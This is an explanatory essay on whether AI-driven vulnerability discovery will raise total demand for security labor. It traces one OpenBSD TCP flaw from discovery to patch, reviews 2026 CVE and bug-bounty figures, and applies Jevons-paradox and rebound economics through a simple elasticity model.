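# Will AI vulnerability discovery increase total demand for security labor?

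## How a flaw is found and fixed, and who does the work

A software vulnerability, or flaw, is a defect in a program that someone could use to break its security, for instance to crash a machine, read private files or take over a computer. Almost all large programs contain some. To fix one, people have to suspect it exists, confirm it, decide how much it matters, change the code, check the change and publish it. Then everyone who runs the program has to install the new version. Security labor means all the hours spent on these steps, whether by security specialists, programmers, IT departments or volunteers.

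During 2025 and 2026, artificial intelligence made finding flaws, the first step in this process, much easier. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report on the AI company's effort to find flaws in widely used software, says that progress in security used to be limited by how fast flaws could be found and is now limited by how fast they can be checked, reported and fixed. Whether this means more work for people, less work or different work depends on those later steps, which are easiest to see by following a single flaw.

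### One flaw in OpenBSD

OpenBSD is a free operating system known mainly for its security. For 27 years it contained a flaw in its handling of TCP, the protocol by which computers exchange numbered pieces of data over the internet. A TCP option called selective acknowledgement lets the receiving computer report several separate stretches of data that have arrived, and OpenBSD keeps a list of the gaps between them. For each new acknowledgement, the code checked that the end of the stretch was plausible but didn't check the start. This omission did almost no harm by itself, but if one acknowledgement deleted the only gap on the list and also added a new gap at the end, the code wrote to an invalid memory address and the machine crashed. To trigger the crash, the start of the stretch had to test as both below one number and above another, larger number. This was possible because TCP's counters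 wrap around at 32 bits, so a start placed about two billion away from the real data overflowed the arithmetic and made both comparisons come out true.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how an Anthropic language model found the flaw. The researchers put the program and its source code in an isolated container and gave the model a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to look for a vulnerability. The model read code, guessed at a defect, and ran the software to test the guess. It then either reported that it had found nothing or produced a report with a working demonstration. To spread the search, the researchers had the model rate files from 1 to 5 by how likely each was to contain a flaw, then started separate runs on separate files, beginning with the most likely. People chose the target and built the set-up but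 took almost no part in the search. In other cases, the finder may be an employee of the software's maker, an academic, or a freelancer hoping for a bug bounty, a payment for reporting a flaw.

The search produces findings, which are reports that a flaw may exist. Triage means checking whether each finding is real, discarding duplicates and ranking the rest by urgency. Carlini and colleagues had another copy of the model filter the reports, then sent the most severe ones to professional contractors, who validated them by hand before anyone contacted the maintainers who look after the software's code. Validation is fairly easy when a flaw causes a crash, because the machine either goes down or stays up. *Demystifying AI Exploits* (Czarniak, 2026), a guide from Google's security consultancy Mandiant, contrasts crashes with flaws in authorization or business logic, where only someone who knows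 what the software is supposed to allow can tell a defect from intended behavior.

The maintainers then do part of the triage again. A plausible report can require them to reconstruct unfamiliar code, work out whether an attacker controls the input, check which versions the flaw affects, and reproduce the attack or rule it out (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026, *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*). A false report can take as long as a true one. A company can budget for that time, but many open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and reuse, depend on volunteers who work in their evenings. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, changed their routine in October 2026 because of the load. They now take findings of low and medium severity in public, where more people can help assess and fix them, and keep the private channel for serious ones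 (Cornelißen, 2026, *100.000 CVEs*).

Judging a flaw's impact is a separate task, and people can disagree about it. Carlini and colleagues called the TCP flaw the most critical one their search found in OpenBSD, because a remote attacker could repeatedly crash machines and perhaps bring down a company's network. But OpenBSD's developers labeled the repair a "reliability fix", according to heise online's *OpenBSD 7.9*.

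The fix was three lines of code, but its length is a poor guide to the hours of work behind it. A developer has to understand the list, the missing check and the wrap-around before knowing which lines to write. Someone also has to consider whether the change breaks anything else, test it, and prepare it for each version still in use. The OpenBSD developer bluhm (2026) announced patches for two versions in *OpenBSD Errata* on 20 March, with ready-made updates for three types of processor. The patch file (OpenBSD, 2026) is dated 25 March. By either date, the fix was out about two weeks before Anthropic publicly disclosed the flaw.

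After a fix is released, every machine that hasn't installed it is still exposed. OpenBSD users with the system's update tool could fetch and install the fix automatically. Anyone working from source code had to verify the file's signature, apply the change, compile a new kernel (the core of the operating system) and install it. In a large organization, IT staff do this work, and they must also know which machines run the software and which of many waiting updates to install first. Czarniak offers a sample scoring formula that gives a flaw's technical severity only a fifth of the weight. It gives two-fifths to how exposed and sensitive the affected machine is, and two-fifths to the evidence that attackers are using the flaw or soon could. Some organizations also face deadlines. Cornelißen notes that in the worst cases, a June 2026 directive from the US cybersecurity agency CISA gives federal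 agencies three days and also requires a forensic check for intruders.

Remediation is all the work from writing a fix to installing it. The backlog is the set of confirmed flaws that nobody has fixed yet.

### Whom the job counts leave out

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics classifies information security analysts as a separate occupation, but people in other occupations do much of the work just described.

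| Step | Who usually does it | Where they stand in official job counts |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Researchers at software makers and security firms, academics, bounty hunters | Employed researchers appear, though often under another occupation; the bureau's survey of employers misses the self-employed |
| Triage and judging impact | Security engineers, contractors, maintainers | Employees appear; unpaid maintainers do not |
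| Writing, reviewing and testing the fix | Developers, testers, maintainers | Employees appear as developers or testers; volunteers do not appear |
| Release | Developers and release engineers, maintainers | As above |
| Installation | IT staff, ordinary users | Staff appear as system administrators or support workers; users do not appear |

Volunteer maintainers appear in these statistics, if at all, under their paid jobs. Occupational counts also record each worker's job but not how many hours they spend on security. If a software company moved half its developers onto security fixes for a month, the number of information security analysts would not change.

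### Three meanings of demand

"Demand for security labor" can mean any of three quantities. Work required is the number of human hours needed to triage and remediate known flaws, plus the human time spent finding them. Work paid for is the number of those hours that someone buys through salaries, contracts or bounties. Jobs are the number of positions, usually those with "security" in the title.

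The security work a company needs can exceed the hours it pays for. For example, a hypothetical company receives 1,000 findings a year, and each takes ten human hours to handle, for a total of 10,000 hours. Its five security engineers work 1,600 hours each, or 8,000 paid hours, so 2,000 hours of work go undone.

AI tools then triple the findings to 3,000 and halve the human time each one takes, so the work required rises to 15,000 hours. To pay for the tools, the company cuts one engineer, which leaves 6,400 engineer hours, and it tells its ordinary developers to spend 2,000 hours on security fixes. It now pays for 8,400 hours of security labor.

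The work required has risen by 50 percent and the work paid for by 5 percent, while security jobs have fallen by 20 percent. The undone work has grown from 2,000 hours to 6,600. With different numbers, jobs could also have risen. If the tools had cut the time per finding to two hours, the work required would have fallen to 6,000 hours, less than the company was already paying for.

### What a thousand runs bought

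Automated systems were finding real flaws before Anthropic's campaign. In August 2025, systems competing in the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defense research agency DARPA, found and patched flaws that the organizers had planted in open-source code. They also found some real ones. In April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 partner organizations access to Mythos Preview, and in May it reported that together they had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity. Several partners said their rate of discovery had risen more than tenfold.

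The best-known cost figure comes from the OpenBSD search. Carlini and colleagues ran their set-up about a thousand times for a total of under $20,000, and got several dozen findings besides the TCP flaw. The run that found the TCP flaw cost under $50, but as they point out, that figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed.

Dividing the total by the findings gives a better number, though still a limited one. Pesoli and colleagues read "several dozen" as 24 to 48, which puts the cost at no more than $417 to $833 per reported finding. To show what this leaves out, they split the cost of a whole campaign into five parts:

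C_total = C_G + C_V + C_I + C_R + C_T

C_G is the cost of generating candidate reports, including model use and computing. C_V is the cost of validating them and removing duplicates, C_I of establishing their impact, and C_R of preparing tests and a proposed patch. C_T is the cost of maintainers' work to prioritize, review and ship the fix. The $20,000 is essentially C_G. The divisor also changes, because the cost per fixed flaw is the total cost divided by the number of genuine flaws that were fixed. The published account of the OpenBSD search doesn't include that number.

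As a rough example, suppose the search produced 48 findings and half were genuine. Generating them would then cost up to $833 per genuine flaw. Pesoli and colleagues assume elsewhere, for illustration, that an expert takes between half an hour and two hours to validate a report, at $100 to $250 an hour. At those rates, checking all the findings would add $100 to $1,000 per genuine flaw, so checking could cost about as much as finding, even before anyone writes a patch. Other people also do this later work, and Anthropic's $20,000 doesn't include the time OpenBSD's developers spent on their three-line fix.

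By 22 May 2026, Anthropic's larger scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects had produced 23,019 candidate flaws, of which Mythos Preview rated 6,202 high or critical. People, mostly at six outside security firms, had assessed 1,752 of those 6,202 and found that 1,587, about nine in ten, were real, but they confirmed the high or critical rating for only 1,094. Anthropic had reported 530 high or critical flaws to maintainers, including some passed on unchecked at the maintainers' request. Maintainers had patched 75 of the 530, so remediation coverage, the share of identified flaws that have been fixed, was about 14 percent even among the serious flaws reported to them.

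That figure dates from early on, when many maintainers were still within the 90 days they usually get before a flaw becomes public. Anthropic also thought it had missed some fixes that maintainers hadn't announced. But it attributed the low figure partly to overloaded maintainers, some of whom had asked it to send reports more slowly. Companies using a related Anthropic tool on their own code patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic says this difference is largely because the companies' employees were fixing their own software, while the maintainers are mostly volunteers answering outsiders' reports.

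### The flood in numbers

Each entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities has an identifier called a CVE. *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025* (Loupia, 2026), citing the security firm VulnCheck, reports that more than 100,000 CVEs were recorded between January and mid-November, over twice the total for all of 2025. Cornelißen gives VulnCheck's exact count on 13 November as 100,222. Another tracker, CVE.ICU, had 97,664 the next morning, against 48,150 for all of 2025. Monthly disclosures also rose during the year, from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, according to Google's threat researchers (Greig, 2026, *Google*).

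VulnCheck attributes most of the growth to searching with AI. Anthropic's program directly accounts for little of it. VulnCheck credited the company with 442 CVEs up to 9 November, about half a percent of the year's total, and the rest came from many other researchers and firms. Some of the longer-run growth in published records occurred because more organizations are now allowed to issue identifiers, according to Zero Day Clock, a public tracker of vulnerability data.

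Microsoft's figures avoid most of that problem because they cover one company fixing its own products. On 13 October 2026 it released fixes for more than 1,400 flaws, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026). Its previous record for a full year was 1,261, in 2020. It fixed another 1,093 in November, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (2026), taking the year's total past 5,100. A year earlier it had averaged about 100 a month. Microsoft credits AI with helping to find and fix the flaws.

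These totals don't convert neatly into hours. Microsoft's engineers had to produce 1,400 fixes, but customers receive them bundled into far fewer updates. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* covers a forecast that is now out of date. Its advice was that teams that maintain code should expect roughly double the work, while teams that patch running systems should expect a steady load. By October, security experts were warning that the load had also grown for those who install updates, because corporate teams often have to test individual updates before allowing them onto a network.

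## The case that cheaper discovery creates more security work

Aaron Levie, who runs the business file-storage company Box, predicted a "security engineer boom" in May 2026, the month Anthropic announced that its partners had found their first ten thousand serious flaws. He had already made the general argument in his essay *Jevons Paradox for Knowledge Work*, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025). The essay forecasts that most future AI use will go to tasks workers don't do today, such as reviewing contracts that would otherwise go unreviewed. In O'Reilly's *The World Needs More Software Engineers*, Levie says engineers have clustered at technology companies because software projects elsewhere usually cost too much to be worth starting. He argues that if AI makes engineers two to ten times as productive, many of those projects will become worthwhile and companies across the economy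 will start hiring engineers. The article adds that the net effect on software employment isn't clear yet.

This argument seems to apply to security. Expert code review has been expensive, so a typical company might pay specialists to examine only its payment system. Once a model can review all of the company's code cheaply, someone has to confirm, assess and fix each flaw it finds. The company did none of that work when it didn't know about the flaws.

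Companies searching their own products have found many flaws in early results. Cloudflare, which carries and protects a large share of web traffic, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser. One release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times the usual number of patches. Anthropic says serious flaws found by its model take an average of two weeks to patch.

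In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) finds it odd that developers had patched so few of the flaws, and objects that Anthropic asks for trust instead of releasing the details. His doubts are a good reason not to rely on Anthropic's totals, but Microsoft's count of its own fixes, more than 5,100 by November, doesn't depend on them.

Kara Sprague, chief executive of HackerOne, makes the fullest case for more human work in security specifically. HackerOne runs bug bounty programs for other companies, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but it also sees a lot of reports. She says in McKinsey's *HackerOne CEO Kara Sprague on how AI is reshaping cybersecurity* that reports on its platform rose 76 percent in a year while the valid share held steady, so the number of real flaws rose by about as much. Sprague (2026), in *AI Won't Make Bug Bounty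 Hunters Obsolete. It Makes Them Indispensable*, adds that customers cut their time to fix critical flaws by roughly 70 percent, but their backlog of critical flaws still grew. She attributes most of the delay to the steps before the repair, when someone has to confirm the flaw, work out what it threatens and send it to the right team. She thinks AI can draft a patch, but a person has to certify it and decide which flaws would hurt the business most if left open.

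Time to fix usually means the calendar days between the report of a flaw and its repair, so a 70 percent cut doesn't show that a fix takes 70 percent fewer hours of work. A company could get the same cut by fixing critical flaws first. The growing backlog is better evidence, because it means new work arrived faster than customers finished it.

Employers also seem to be hiring. Security job listings were up 11 percent in early 2026, according to Gizmodo's *There's at Least One Job That AI Isn't Killing*. But a few months of listings don't show whether the economic mechanism behind Levie's prediction applies here.

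### Coal, iron and sewing machines

In *The Coal Question* (1865), the English economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient engines and furnaces would make Britain burn more coal, an effect now called the Jevons paradox. He worried that the country would use up its coal. Many people hoped that efficiency would make the supply last longer, which Jevons called "wholly a confusion of ideas."

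Jevons reasoned that the coal an industry burns equals the number of works (furnaces, say) times the average amount each one burns. If a new method lets a blast furnace make the same iron with less coal, profits rise, investors build more furnaces, the price of iron falls, and customers buy more iron. Eventually the additional furnaces burn more coal than the new method saves. Jevons allowed that this might not happen within every industry, but he thought that growth in one industry would then increase coal use in others.

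Jevons's best example is Scottish iron. Coal use per ton of iron fell to less than a third of its earlier level, yet the trade's total coal use rose tenfold, so iron output must have grown at least thirtyfold. Not all of that growth came from saving coal, since railways and a growing population would have increased demand for iron anyway.

Jevons also described an early steam engine by Thomas Savery, which wasted so much heat that it never came into general use. It "consumed no coal, because its rate of consumption was too high". This is probably the closest parallel to security. If an expert review costs more than a company will pay, the company buys none, and nobody works on the flaws in its code. A cheaper review can then create that work.

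Jevons himself applied his argument about coal to labor. He wrote that new machinery puts people out of work at first, but that demand for the cheaper product eventually employs more people than before, often including those who were displaced. He thought seamstresses, for example, had gained from the sewing machine.

### How often efficiency backfires

Economists now call the general effect a rebound. They define it as the share of an expected saving that people use up by changing what they do:

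R = 1 − (actual saving / potential saving)

*The Rebound Effect and Energy Efficiency Policy* (Gillingham, Rapson and Wagner, 2014) illustrates the rebound effect with an air conditioner that uses 100 kilowatt-hours of electricity a year. A more efficient model should save 10 kilowatt-hours. If the owner uses 1 extra kilowatt-hour by running it more because cooling is now cheaper, the actual saving is 9 and the rebound is 10 percent. When the rebound exceeds 100 percent, total energy use rises. This is the Jevons paradox, which energy economists also call backfire.

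The size of the rebound depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one percent. If the elasticity is 0.5, extra use cancels about half the saving from a small improvement in efficiency. If it is above 1, extra use exceeds the saving, which is called backfire.

Energy research gives only limited support to the view that the paradox is the normal outcome. Gillingham and colleagues found little evidence for backfire. Stern (2020), in *How Large is the Economy-Wide Rebound Effect?*, reviewed later work and found more mixed results. Direct rebound, where people use more of the thing that got cheaper, tends to be modest. But some newer estimates for whole economies, which also count the energy people use when they spend their savings on other things, are near 100 percent.

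For security labor, the direct effect is the better comparison. If a company spends what it saves on finding flaws on advertising, that might raise energy use somewhere in the economy, but it doesn't add security hours. The closest energy evidence therefore suggests that a rebound would offset only part of the saving in hours, leaving the total lower. That evidence is far from decisive, because a household wants only so much cooling, while most companies have probably never come close to having all their code examined.

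### Cloth, steel, cars and software

Better evidence on labor itself comes from the economist James Bessen's *Automation and Jobs* (2017), which used two centuries of data on the American textile, steel and car industries. Manufacturing jobs grew alongside productivity for a century or more before higher productivity began to reduce employment. Bessen attributes the change to the elasticity of demand. While demand was elastic, each fall in price increased sales so much that the industry needed more workers, even though each yard of cloth or ton of steel took less work.

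This effect can end, as it did with cloth. During the 19th century, machines removed most of the labor from making cloth, the price collapsed, and people bought far more. By the middle of the 20th century, people had plenty of clothes and didn't buy much more when prices fell further, so the next improvements in productivity reduced the number of jobs.

*Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs* (Bessen, 2026) argues that software is still in the elastic phase. Output per American developer grew 3.9 percent a year from 2003 to 2022 and 6.0 percent a year from 2022 to 2025, but total software output grew faster, at about 9.3 percent. The United States had a record 2.5 million developers in February 2026, over 400,000 more than when ChatGPT came out. Bessen calls the recent productivity figures only suggestive because they cover so few years. He also says the growth could end if buyers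 stop wanting new or better software, or if companies learn to make it without people.

Automation hasn't increased employment in every occupation. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, expects AI to expand law, accounting and consulting as Jevons described. But Angelo (2026), reporting his forecast in *A 160-year-old paradox explains why AI will create more lawyers and accountants*, points out that cash machines didn't raise the number of bank tellers in the long run. Accounting software eliminated many bookkeeping jobs while the accounting industry grew, and the growth went to a smaller number of more qualified accountants. Angelo thinks the outcome depends on whether there is large unmet demand for the cheaper service or most people who wanted it were already getting it.

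*Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) adds a second condition to elastic demand. Technology must also be a poor substitute for the people doing the work, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. At σ = 0.5, employers find it hard to replace workers with machines even when machines get much cheaper. At σ = 5, they replace workers readily, and machines could meet even an enormous increase in demand for secure software by themselves. Levie's prediction therefore holds only if buyers want much more security when it gets cheaper and important parts of the work remain with people.

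### Deriving the condition

A small model shows how elastic demand would have to be. Suppose each fixed flaw takes a human hours to find and b human hours to fix, where fixing includes triage. AI divides the finding time by k and leaves the fixing time alone. The labor in one fixed flaw is then

c = a/k + b

Assume for now that labor is the only cost, so that c is also the price of a fixed flaw, measured in hours of wages. If demand has a constant elasticity e, the number of flaws that buyers pay to have fixed is

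N = M × c^(−e)

where M stands for the size of the market. Total labor is the number of fixed flaws times the hours in each:

L = N × c = M × (a/k + b)^(1−e)

AI makes c smaller. If e is below 1, the exponent is positive and total labor falls. If e is 1, the exponent is zero and total labor doesn't change. If e is above 1, the exponent is negative and total labor rises, which is the Jevons case.

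Fixing labor follows a different rule, because the hours of fixing per flaw haven't changed:

L_fix = b × N = b × M × (a/k + b)^(−e)

People spend more hours fixing flaws whenever e is above zero, that is, whenever cheaper discovery leads buyers to have even slightly more flaws fixed.

The price includes b because finding a flaw does little by itself to protect anyone. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026) makes a similar point about using AI to evaluate work of any kind. Demand depends on the cost of a usable result, which includes human review as well as running the model. Cheaper evaluation may not lead to much more of it if most of the cost is review or if people don't trust the evaluator.

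If a = 30, b = 10 and k = 10, each fixed flaw takes 40 hours before AI and 13 afterward. A market that used to fix 100 flaws changes as follows.

| | Flaws fixed | Finding hours | Fixing hours | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 3,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| After, e = 0 | 100 | 300 | 1,000 | 1,300 |
| After, e = 0.5 | 175 | 526 | 1,754 | 2,280 |
| After, e = 1 | 308 | 923 | 3,077 | 4,000 |
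| After, e = 1.5 | 540 | 1,619 | 5,397 | 7,016 |

At an elasticity of 0.5, total labor falls by 43 percent while fixing labor rises by 75 percent. Developers who fix flaws could accurately report a boom in the same market where people who find flaws for a living see a collapse. At an elasticity of 1.5, total labor rises by 75 percent and fixing labor more than quintuples.

Hours spent finding flaws fall in every row. They would rise only if the number of fixed flaws grew more than tenfold, which requires an elasticity above about 2.05. *The Directions of Technical Change* (2026) derives a related result for the tasks within a single job. A person who gets better at one task spends a larger share of their time on it only if the tasks can substitute for each other, and a smaller share if the job needs both. Finding and fixing are both needed, and in the example finding drops from 75 percent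 of the hours to 23 percent.

The result also depends on finding a flaw taking longer than fixing it. If a flaw instead takes 10 hours to find and 30 to fix, a tenfold improvement in finding reduces the labor per fixed flaw only from 40 hours to 31. Total labor then falls by 12 percent at an elasticity of 0.5 and rises by 14 percent at 1.5. The original example has a limit too, because each flaw would still take 10 hours to fix even if finding it took no human time. Going from a tenfold improvement to an infinite one therefore reduces the labor per fixed flaw only from 13 hours to 10. After the first large drop in discovery time, further improvements in discovery tools matter much less than the time it takes to fix flaws.

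Assuming a constant elasticity simplifies the calculation, but Bessen's history of cloth suggests that it won't hold over a price change this large. Suppose e is 1.5 while the time required falls from 40 hours to 20, and 0.5 after that, because buyers have had their most important code examined and care less about the rest. Total labor rises to 41 percent above its starting level, then falls to 14 percent above it by the time the requirement reaches 13 hours. Someone who measured the market at 20 hours would see that labor had grown and might expect the growth to continue.

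### Paying for the machine

The model so far leaves out the cost of AI. Gillingham and colleagues distinguish efficiency improvements that cost nothing from those that make the product more expensive, because the second kind leaves people a smaller saving to respond to. AI discovery requires paying for computing, so suppose buyers also pay a machine fee equal to 5 hours of wages for each fixed flaw. The price of each fix is then equal to 18 hours of wages, but only 13 hours' worth pays for labor.

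Demand responds to the price, which has dropped from 40 to 18, while labor per flaw has dropped from 40 to 13. Total labor therefore changes by a factor of

(13/40) × (40/18)^e

To exceed 1, this needs

e > ln(40/13) / ln(40/18) ≈ 1.41

With the fee, total labor rises by about 8 percent at an elasticity of 1.5, compared with 75 percent when the machine is free. At an elasticity of 0.5, total labor falls by 52 percent, though labor spent on fixing vulnerabilities still rises by about half.

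A fee equal to five hours of expert wages is plausible. At the $100 to $250 an hour that Pesoli and colleagues assumed, that would be $500 to $1,250, and the OpenBSD search cost between $417 and $833 per reported finding. A fee worth 15 hours would raise the threshold elasticity above 3. At 27 hours, the price wouldn't fall at all, and no elasticity would be high enough. Cheaper computing lowers the threshold toward 1.

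### What could stand in for e

Nobody has measured e for security. An estimate would need to show how many more flaws a buyer gets fixed when the full price of fixing each one falls and nothing else changes. The available figures approximate this in different ways, and each has a problem.

In Bessen's data, software output grew 9.3 percent and productivity grew 6.0 percent. If prices had fallen exactly as fast as productivity rose, this would imply a price elasticity of demand of about 1.5. The true figure is probably lower, because people also bought more software for reasons unrelated to price, such as the spread of smartphones and rising incomes. Software is also a doubtful guide to security, because customers want new software for what it does, while fixing a flaw is valuable only because it might prevent an attack.

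HackerOne's figures are more directly relevant. Sprague says researchers earned more than $47 million through its bounty platform in the first half of 2026, up more than 25 percent from a year earlier. Reports rose 76 percent and the share that were valid held steady, which suggests the average payment per valid report fell by about 30 percent. Total spending rose as the price fell, which is consistent with elastic demand.

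That calculation calls for caution because the two figures may cover different periods and customers, and HackerOne may simply have signed up more companies. Companies also set bounty rewards in advance and pay for the valid reports they receive, so a jump in reports can raise their spending before they've decided whether to spend more. Bounties pay for finding flaws, so payouts don't measure the hours spent fixing them. Sprague argues that payouts would be falling if AI were pushing researchers aside, but payouts could grow while researchers worked fewer hours or while a smaller group earned most of the money. She acknowledges that the growth isn't evenly shared and that easy findings now pay less.

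The e in the model measures how buyers respond to a lower price, so it can't be taken from a study of how researchers respond to higher pay. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (2025) is a study of the second kind. It compared the flow of reports before and after some programs raised their rewards, and estimated an elasticity of 0.206, with a doubled reward bringing in about 20 percent more bugs a month. That is an elasticity of supply, and using it for e would give an unfounded prediction of a large fall in total labor.

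A useful study would follow companies as they got access to cheap AI discovery at different times or prices, and compare them with similar companies that don't have it yet. It would count both the flaws fixed and the hours worked, including those of ordinary developers. Anthropic's limited release to its partners roughly created these conditions, but the partners were not typical because Anthropic chose organizations whose software matters to many others.

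### Work that nobody chose

The coal analogy has a weakness that a better estimate of e wouldn't fix. Jevons's ironmasters chose to burn more coal, but only some security work is voluntary. Owners built new furnaces because they expected them to be profitable, and could shut them down if iron stopped selling. Similarly, companies that scan their own code with an AI tool decide how much to scan, and can stop when the findings no longer seem worth the effort.

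But people outside a project can also search its code without permission. When they report a flaw, the maintainers have to do the rest of the work. The number of reports then depends on how much time and money outsiders must spend searching, and they have no reason to take the maintainers' time into account. Unlike furnace owners, who chose how much coal to buy, maintainers don't choose how many reports they receive, and those reports may come with a 90-day deadline.

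A volunteer project might receive 40 vulnerability reports a year. Each takes two hours to check, half turn out to be real, and each real one takes another eight hours to fix, for a total of 240 hours. If cheap AI tools let outsiders send 200 reports of the same quality, the total rises to 1,200 hours. The required work grows fivefold even though nobody connected with the project wanted more of it, while paid work stays at zero. If the maintainers continue to give 240 hours, 960 hours of work go undone.

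The open-source maintainers who asked Anthropic to slow down were getting the search for free, and often the checking as well, but they still had to design the patches. In May, Anthropic had another 827 confirmed high or critical flaws waiting to be disclosed. The maintainers' requests show that offering people more findings, even for free, is not the same as those people buying more security, though they don't show that demand for fixed flaws is inelastic.

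Bug bounties are partly chosen and partly imposed work. A company invites reports and sets the reward, but it doesn't control how many arrive. Sprague says that anyone can now generate a plausible report, and that HackerOne changed its triage in 2026 so that researchers with a good record get attention first and others wait longer. A company can lower its rewards or close the program, but closing it reduces the number of reports without fixing the flaws.

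Attackers impose work more harshly, because they exploit flaws rather than asking anyone to fix them. Sprague told McKinsey that the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use in an attack has dropped from over two years in 2018 to less than a day. If attackers can search the same code with similar tools, a flaw that was safe to ignore last year may not be safe now, and a company has to buy more security even if lower prices alone wouldn't have persuaded it to.

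In the model, a greater danger of attack raises M, so buyers want more fixes at every price, while falling costs move them along a given demand curve. A larger M can increase total labor even when demand is inelastic. At an elasticity of 0.5 and with no machine fee, AI cuts the example market from 4,000 hours to 2,280. If the danger of attack raised M by 75 percent, the total would return to about 4,000 hours, and any larger increase would produce growth. Levie could therefore be right about a boom in security engineering even if the Jevons paradox explains little of it.

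It also makes e harder to estimate from what happened in 2026. Discovery got cheaper for defenders and attackers at about the same time, so a company that fixed twice as many flaws may have been responding to a lower price, to greater danger, or to reports it never asked for. Growth from lower prices should slow once buyers have had the code they care about examined, as it did with cloth. But attackers and outside researchers can continue to create work for as long as they keep finding flaws, even if defenders lack the staff or money to keep up.

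## The case that AI takes over the work, and the case that it changes which skills are wanted

Levie and Sprague both expect people to do much of the work that follows discovery. If AI takes over that work too, companies could fix many more flaws and still need fewer hours of human labor. Several well-known security researchers predicted something close to this in 2026. Others think total demand matters less than which skills are in demand, because AI will make some security skills scarcer and others nearly worthless. Both groups divide a job into tasks and ask which ones machines can do.

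### Tasks lost and tasks gained

*Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) describes three ways technology changes the demand for workers. The displacement effect is the fall in demand when machines take over tasks that people used to do. The productivity effect is the rise in demand when automation makes a product cheaper, people buy more of it, and employers need more labor for the tasks machines can't do. The reinstatement effect is the extra demand that comes from new tasks in which people have an advantage over machines.

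For security labor, a simplified version fits on one line:

L = N × (h − d + r)

L is total human hours, and N is the number of flaws fixed. Before automation, each flaw took h human hours. Machines take over d of those hours (displacement), and new tasks add r hours (reinstatement). The productivity effect raises N. All three effects can occur at every step.

| Step | Displacement | Productivity | Reinstatement |
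|---|---|---|---|
| Finding | Models read code and test guesses in place of researchers | Companies search code that nobody had examined | People choose targets and run the search systems |
| Triage | Models reproduce flaws and discard duplicates | More findings reach the people who judge impact | People audit the models' verdicts |
| Patching | Models write the change and its tests | Developers have more patches to review | People decide which changes a model may make without approval |
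| Release and installation | Automated systems build, test and distribute updates | More updates reach machines that need hands-on work | People build test copies of networks and handle failed updates |

The Jevons argument is about N. The argument that AI takes over the work is that d will get close to h at every step while r stays small. Economic theory doesn't rule this out. Acemoglu and Restrepo show that new tasks always raise the demand for labor, but nothing guarantees that new tasks will appear as fast as machines take over old ones. They attribute the slow growth of US employment in the three decades before 2019 partly to machines displacing workers faster, especially in manufacturing, and partly to new tasks adding less to the demand for labor.

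### The argument that machines will do every step

Thomas Ptacek, who spent 15 years finding and exploiting vulnerabilities professionally, predicts in *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* (2026) that "AI agents will supplant most human vulnerability research." He argues that the work suits language models unusually well. A researcher matches code against known types of flaw, then works out whether an attacker's input can reach the flaw. Models have already absorbed huge amounts of source code and every documented type of flaw. It's easy to test whether an attack works, and an agent doesn't get bored. Ptacek estimates that researchers have spent 20 percent of their time on computer science and 80 percent on what he calls enormous jigsaw puzzles, which he says everybody can now solve with AI.

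He also thinks a shortage of expert attention has protected a lot of software. The best researchers studied browsers and phones, where finding a flaw brought money and status, and mostly ignored printers, routers and databases. AI agents can search for flaws in all of these products.

Ptacek's evidence for triage comes from Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic, first author of the account of the OpenBSD search. Carlini had used an earlier model in much the same way, having it search file by file and then check its own reports. According to Ptacek, almost all the reports that passed this check were correct. This process automates the search and much of the checking, but not the judgment of how serious a flaw is. When people reviewed the later Mythos Preview findings, they upheld the model's high or critical rating for only about six in ten.

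Carlini's claim about the models is narrower than Ptacek's prediction. In a podcast remark quoted by the blogger rob137 (2026), he called them "better vulnerability researchers than me", but added that he would still win on a self-contained piece of code 300 lines long. He loses to them because he can't read every file in the Linux kernel. This distinction may make little difference to employment, since an employer who wants flaws found cares how many are found and how much finding them costs.

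Joseph Thacker, who has hunted bug bounties for six years, expects the same change to reach freelancers. His post *The Future of Bug Bounty* (2026) opens with "bug bounty will die." He imagines a company running an agent for $50 a day that catches 80 percent of what human hunters find, which leaves the company no reason to pay outsiders for those flaws. In a second post, *AI's Impact on Software and Bug Bounty* (2026), he predicts that reports across the bounty platforms will roughly double in 2026, then decline over the following year or two as companies run the agents themselves.

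HackerOne's 76 percent rise in reports therefore fits Thacker's forecast about as well as Sprague's. Both forecasts include a boom in 2026, so only data from later years can distinguish them. Figures on how researchers work also fit both. Wordfence's *The Increasing Role of AI in Vulnerability Research* (2026) reports that the share of submissions to its WordPress bounty program made with some AI help rose from 16 percent in late November 2025 to about 66 percent the next spring. These self-reported figures show people using AI tools, which could be the last stage before the people leave or just a new way of doing the job.

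Some people who think AI has nearly replaced human researchers in finding vulnerabilities think it is much further from taking over the rest of the work. Filippo Valsorda, who used to lead the security team for Google's programming language Go, says in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (2026) that language models are as good as almost any security researcher and that maintainers can run them without outside help. He concludes that "triage, rapid remediation, and—as ever—prevention are the job now." ISRG (2026), the nonprofit behind the web certificate service Let's Encrypt, similarly doubts that human researchers would reduce the flaws in a program more effectively than models, but notes that the models still often misjudge how severe or exploitable a flaw is.

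### From discovery to automatic repair

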